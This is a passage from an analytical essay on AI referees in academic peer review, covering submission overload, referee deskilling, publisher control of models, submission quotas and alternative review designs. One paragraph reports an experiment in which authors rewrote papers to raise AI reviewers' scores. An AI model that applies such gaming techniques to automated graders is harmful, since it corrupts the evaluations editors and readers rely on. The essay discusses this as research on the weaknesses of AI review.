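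There is data on only part of this loop. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the ACL's conferences, received 62% more submissions in May 2026 than in January but had only 23% more reviewers, according to its letter on the May cycle. The effect on accuracy is disputed. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) uses ICLR's data from 2017 to 2025 to argue that reviews get noisier as a conference grows. But Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker's study of ICLR found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured whether authors submit more weak papers when they think acceptance has come to depend largely on chance.

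Accurate AI review could break the loop in two places. If it reduced the typical error by a third, the weak paper's chance would fall from 3% to about 0.2%. More submissions also do not make an AI less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross point out that journals draw on the same referees, so each has a reason to request more reports than is good for all of them. A journal with its own AI would not draw on the referees other journals need.

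Authors could also run an AI review before submitting and learn that their paper has little chance. Judging by the model, this would help a great deal. In an extreme case where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit without limit, only those with papers good enough to publish submit them.

AI review that authors can game would have the opposite effect. In Baumann's experiment, rewriting papers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points. A gain of that size would raise the weak paper's chance of acceptance from 3% to about 7%, enough to make it worth submitting. If everyone rewrote their papers this way, the score needed for acceptance would rise and the advantage would disappear, but authors who refused would fall behind.

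Even accurate AI review could increase submissions if it is fast. A journal that replies the next day removes most of the wait, and with it much of the burden of submitting. If that burden fell from 5 to 2, a paper with a 3% chance of acceptance would be worth sending again. A journal that adopts a fast AI referee may therefore also need a fee or a limit on submissions.

By making papers easier to write, AI also changes whose papers readers check. In Kuhle's model (*AI-Augmented Research*, 2026), readers can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. As papers multiply, readers ignore unknown authors, trust famous ones and check only those in between, until they check almost nothing. AI helps unknown authors only if checking gets easier faster than writing does. If writing takes half as much effort as before and checking takes a quarter, more unknown authors get read, but if checking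 still takes three quarters, fewer do.

Human referees' bias towards famous authors fits this pattern. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel laureate author, and 65% did when it named only its junior co-author.

### What reviewers learn and owe

Refereeing teaches researchers to judge work that nobody has corrected yet. A doctoral student who referees a paper must decide which of its faults matter, and can often compare their report afterwards with the other referees' reports and the editor's decision. Reading published papers teaches this less well, because papers with serious mistakes have usually been corrected or rejected before publication.

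Refereeing also depends on reciprocity. A paper with three reports takes three people's time, so its authors owe the community about three reviews. Domingo (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Lifecycle of Scientific Manuscripts*, calls this a fragile gift economy because authors advance their careers while referees receive little. If an AI reviews their papers, authors have no favour to return, so journals that still want human referees may find fewer people who feel obliged to help.

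Neither benefit is as strong as it could be. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) notes that reviewers get little formal training and rarely get structured feedback on their reports. Bergstrom and Gross add that preprints have removed one of the rewards of refereeing, an early look at important unpublished work. An AI that comments on a student's draft review might teach the student more than most editors do now.

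Overload tempts conferences to replace their least experienced referees with AI first. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area and programme chairs of AI and human–computer interaction conferences. One said that committee members had 8 to 15 reviews each for a single conference. Another said that using doctoral and master's students as referees can lead to more poor reviews. Since AI reviewers already beat the lowest-rated referees in Kim's study, a conference could improve this year's reviews by letting AI do the students' share. But the students would then get little practice at reviewing, and in ten years the conference would need some of them as area chairs.

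Medicine provides some evidence that experienced people can lose skill too. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

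Referees may be less vulnerable than these doctors. Spotting a growth is a quick visual skill, whereas a referee uses much of the same reasoning as a researcher designing a study. Training programmes have barely improved how well referees detect errors, which also suggests that their ability comes largely from elsewhere. But if AI also takes over more of the research, researchers will get less practice at this reasoning.

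### Whether a journal could go back

Suppose a journal discovers after ten years that its AI has been rejecting sound work in one subfield, and wants its human referees back. If a tenth of the experienced referees leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. The journal could recruit beginners, but it would have few experienced people to teach them or catch errors in their reports.

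This prediction holds only if refereeing skill comes largely from refereeing, and neither research nor teaching can maintain it. Most journals in the field must also switch to AI referees at about the same time, because otherwise a journal that had switched could invite people who still referee for its competitors.

The last assumption may well be false. In an interview on The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), Christopher Leonard of Cactus Communications, which works with publishers on peer review, predicted that the top 5% of journals would probably keep human-led review because they have no shortage of referees. Those journals would preserve some refereeing skill, but they tend to invite established researchers, so they might train few new referees.

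A field could protect itself with fairly little effort by continuing to send a random sample of papers to human referees. If ICLR 2027 had sent a tenth of its 40,458 papers to three referees each, about 12,000 people could have practised by reviewing one paper apiece. Their verdicts might also expose the problem in the subfield long before ten years had passed.

### Who controls the AI referee

Publishers seldom pay referees, so a publisher that replaced them with AI would gain mainly from speed and volume. Domingo reports that open-access journals commonly charge authors more than €3,000 to €5,000 per paper. If such a journal received 5,000 submissions a year and its AI accepted 27% of them instead of 25%, it would publish 100 more papers and collect at least €300,000 more, and few authors or readers would notice the difference.

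Domingo thinks this commercial pressure is the real reason publishers are bringing AI into peer review. That is too sweeping, because AAAI, a scientific society overwhelmed by submissions, also adopted AI reviews. But the pressure matters once a publisher can adjust the AI referee.

A publisher could change which papers it accepts by switching AI models, even if its acceptance policy stayed the same. Verma gave six OpenAI models the same 137 papers and the same ACL guidelines. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than a quarter. A publisher that switched from o3 to the smaller o3-mini could reverse the verdict on about a third of the papers without changing the process described on its website. These models are old, and Verma gave them no target acceptance rate. A journal that set a target would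 avoid the inflated acceptance rates, but a new model might still prefer different papers.

The model's supplier holds part of this power. Verma found that the models strongly favoured caring, benevolence and tolerance of others' views, values instilled by their training. These are good qualities in a general chatbot, but a referee sometimes has to say that a paper is wrong. A supplier can change these tendencies in an update made for different customers.

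In the same interview as Leonard, the publishing consultant Helen King warned that research communities could lose control of their peer review because publishers own the infrastructure and AI systems need constant adjustment. She wants suppliers to disclose how they built their tools. She also thinks publishers may automate within the law, and communities who dislike the result should "vote with their feet".

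Some editors have already resigned over similar disputes. In 2018, ten senior editors of the journal *Nutrients* resigned, alleging that its publisher, MDPI, had pressed them to accept mediocre papers. MDPI disputed this. In late 2024, nearly all the editors of the *Journal of Human Evolution* resigned. They complained, among other things, that Elsevier had begun using AI in production without telling them and that this had introduced errors into articles. Elsevier denied using AI in the journal's production. Either way, the editors evidently did not know how their own journal was produced, and an AI referee would be at least as hard for them to inspect.

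Editors who leave a publisher can usually start a new journal, because the referees are loyal to them and not to the publisher. If the referee is the publisher's AI, the editors lose that advantage. But a new journal could rent a good model for under a dollar per review instead of recruiting hundreds of referees. AI would therefore strengthen publishers only if their systems were much better than those anyone can rent, for instance because they were trained on decades of confidential reports.

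Editors can protect themselves by insisting that they control the prompt and approve every change of model. Before a change, the journal could run the old and new versions on the same 200 past submissions and report how many verdicts differ. Since the same model can give a paper different scores on different days, the journal should also run the old version twice to see how much of the difference is chance.

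### Quotas and reviewing duties

Most venues facing a shortage of referees have limited submissions. The machine learning conferences AISTATS and ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (*Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*) limit submissions from each author. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the total number of submissions instead.

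| Venue | Main limit | Link to reviewing or past record |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author | Only one paper per author if nobody on it is qualified to review |
| AISTATS 2027 | 12 papers per author | Only three for authors never accepted at a leading conference |
| TMLR | Two a year for authors who write alone, nine if every paper has nine authors | Double for reviewers and editors |
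| ACL Rolling Review | As many papers as its reviewers can handle | Papers that bring no qualified reviewer or chair enter a lottery |

TMLR's rule is a compromise. A flat limit of two papers would penalise people who work in large teams, while dividing each paper equally among its authors would let someone who works in teams of nine submit 18. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) gives the general formula, which includes both alternatives.

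Journals in other fields are adopting limits too. The *American Journal of Political Science* announced one in November (AJPS 2026). The public administration journal JPART, whose cap began in July, argues that a limit makes each submission more valuable to its author. In the submission rule, authors must now also count the loss of a place that a better paper could have used. An author with three papers and two places a year will hold back the one with only an 8% chance of acceptance.

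Mild limits on submissions save little reviewing work, however. ICLR's limit of 20 papers would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors the year before. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR's rule for new authors blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours, but it also kept out about 6% of the best papers.

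The rule for new authors is also hard on newcomers, who made up 29% of the simulated authors but led 76% of the blocked papers. The simulation probably understates the rule's usefulness, though, because it assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR reports that it desk-rejected a quarter of the 2026 submissions that brought no reviewer, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs said many of the accepted ones were excellent.

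Requiring authors to review increases the supply of referees and preserves the training that AI could remove. For each submission, AISTATS asks authors to nominate one of themselves who has at least the experience of a second-year doctoral student, so beginners still get practice. ACL Rolling Review plans to mentor people who are not yet qualified. But requiring people to review does not make them careful, and ICML's 795 flagged reviews came from people who had agreed not to use AI. ICLR's chairs admit that their rule encourages qualified reviewers to lend their names to papers they did not help write.

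### Paying referees, publishing first and changing the process

Journals could attract more referees by paying them. At $50 an hour, two four-hour reviews would cost $400 per submission, or $1,600 per published paper at a journal that accepts one in four. An open-access journal that charges €3,000 could afford this, but many society journals could not. Bergstrom and Gross report that modest payments have sped up reviewing in recent trials, at least in the short run. They warn that people who now review out of duty may decide that their time is worth more than the fee.

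Leonard wants to go further and replace volunteers with trained professionals who use AI but write and sign their own reports. Such referees could be fired for careless work, which would make them more accountable than referees at most journals are now. But a referee employed by the publisher may find it harder to reject papers that would earn the publisher money.

Heesen and Bright propose publishing first, which would end the need for referees before publication, but archives also have to cope with the growing number of papers. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, have doubled in two years and that its moderators are struggling to keep up. According to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026), arXiv now accepts only two papers a month from each author.

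Kuhle gives a further reason to keep an archive open. Suppose many readers learn about a field's views from AI summaries, careful papers are right 80% of the time, and papers written with AI all repeat the AI's answer. If the summaries draw on every preprint, they stay correct as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers are AI-written. If an AI referee first removes half the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17%. If it removes more than three quarters of them, the summaries repeat the AI's mistakes even when people wrote every paper. Real AI-written papers do not all agree, so the true limits are probably higher, but removing papers that disagree with the AI would still make mistaken summaries more likely.

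Tang and colleagues study a stranger remedy, in which authors volunteer their papers for a lottery that rejects some before review. In their model, authors who care enough about the quality of the literature enter their weaker papers. The benefit depends on how much reviews improve when referees have less to read. In the main calculations, removing a tenth of all papers cuts the noise in reviews by more than half, which seems far too optimistic.

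Arbuzov and colleagues propose a conference review process in which an optional AI check first returns the fifth of papers that are least ready. One author from each submission serves as a reader, and these readers rank the remaining papers from short summaries, ten at a time. Only the 300 highest-ranked papers out of every 1,000 submissions get three full reviews. In simulation, the process takes 3.4 hours of human time per submission instead of 6, and accepts 95.5% of papers that belong between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now.

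These figures assume that a reader learns as much about a paper by spending six minutes with a summary as by doing a two-hour review. That is doubtful, but each paper would have twenty such readers, and the design keeps its lead in the simulation even if the assumption is far from true. Astronomers have tried something similar. Researchers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope rank each other's short proposals in sets of ten, and over more than 8,000 proposals their rankings varied about as much as expert panellists' individual scores. Most authors at such a conference would get no written review because their papers would never reach the final stage. An AI could write reviews for them that offer advice but don't affect the decision.
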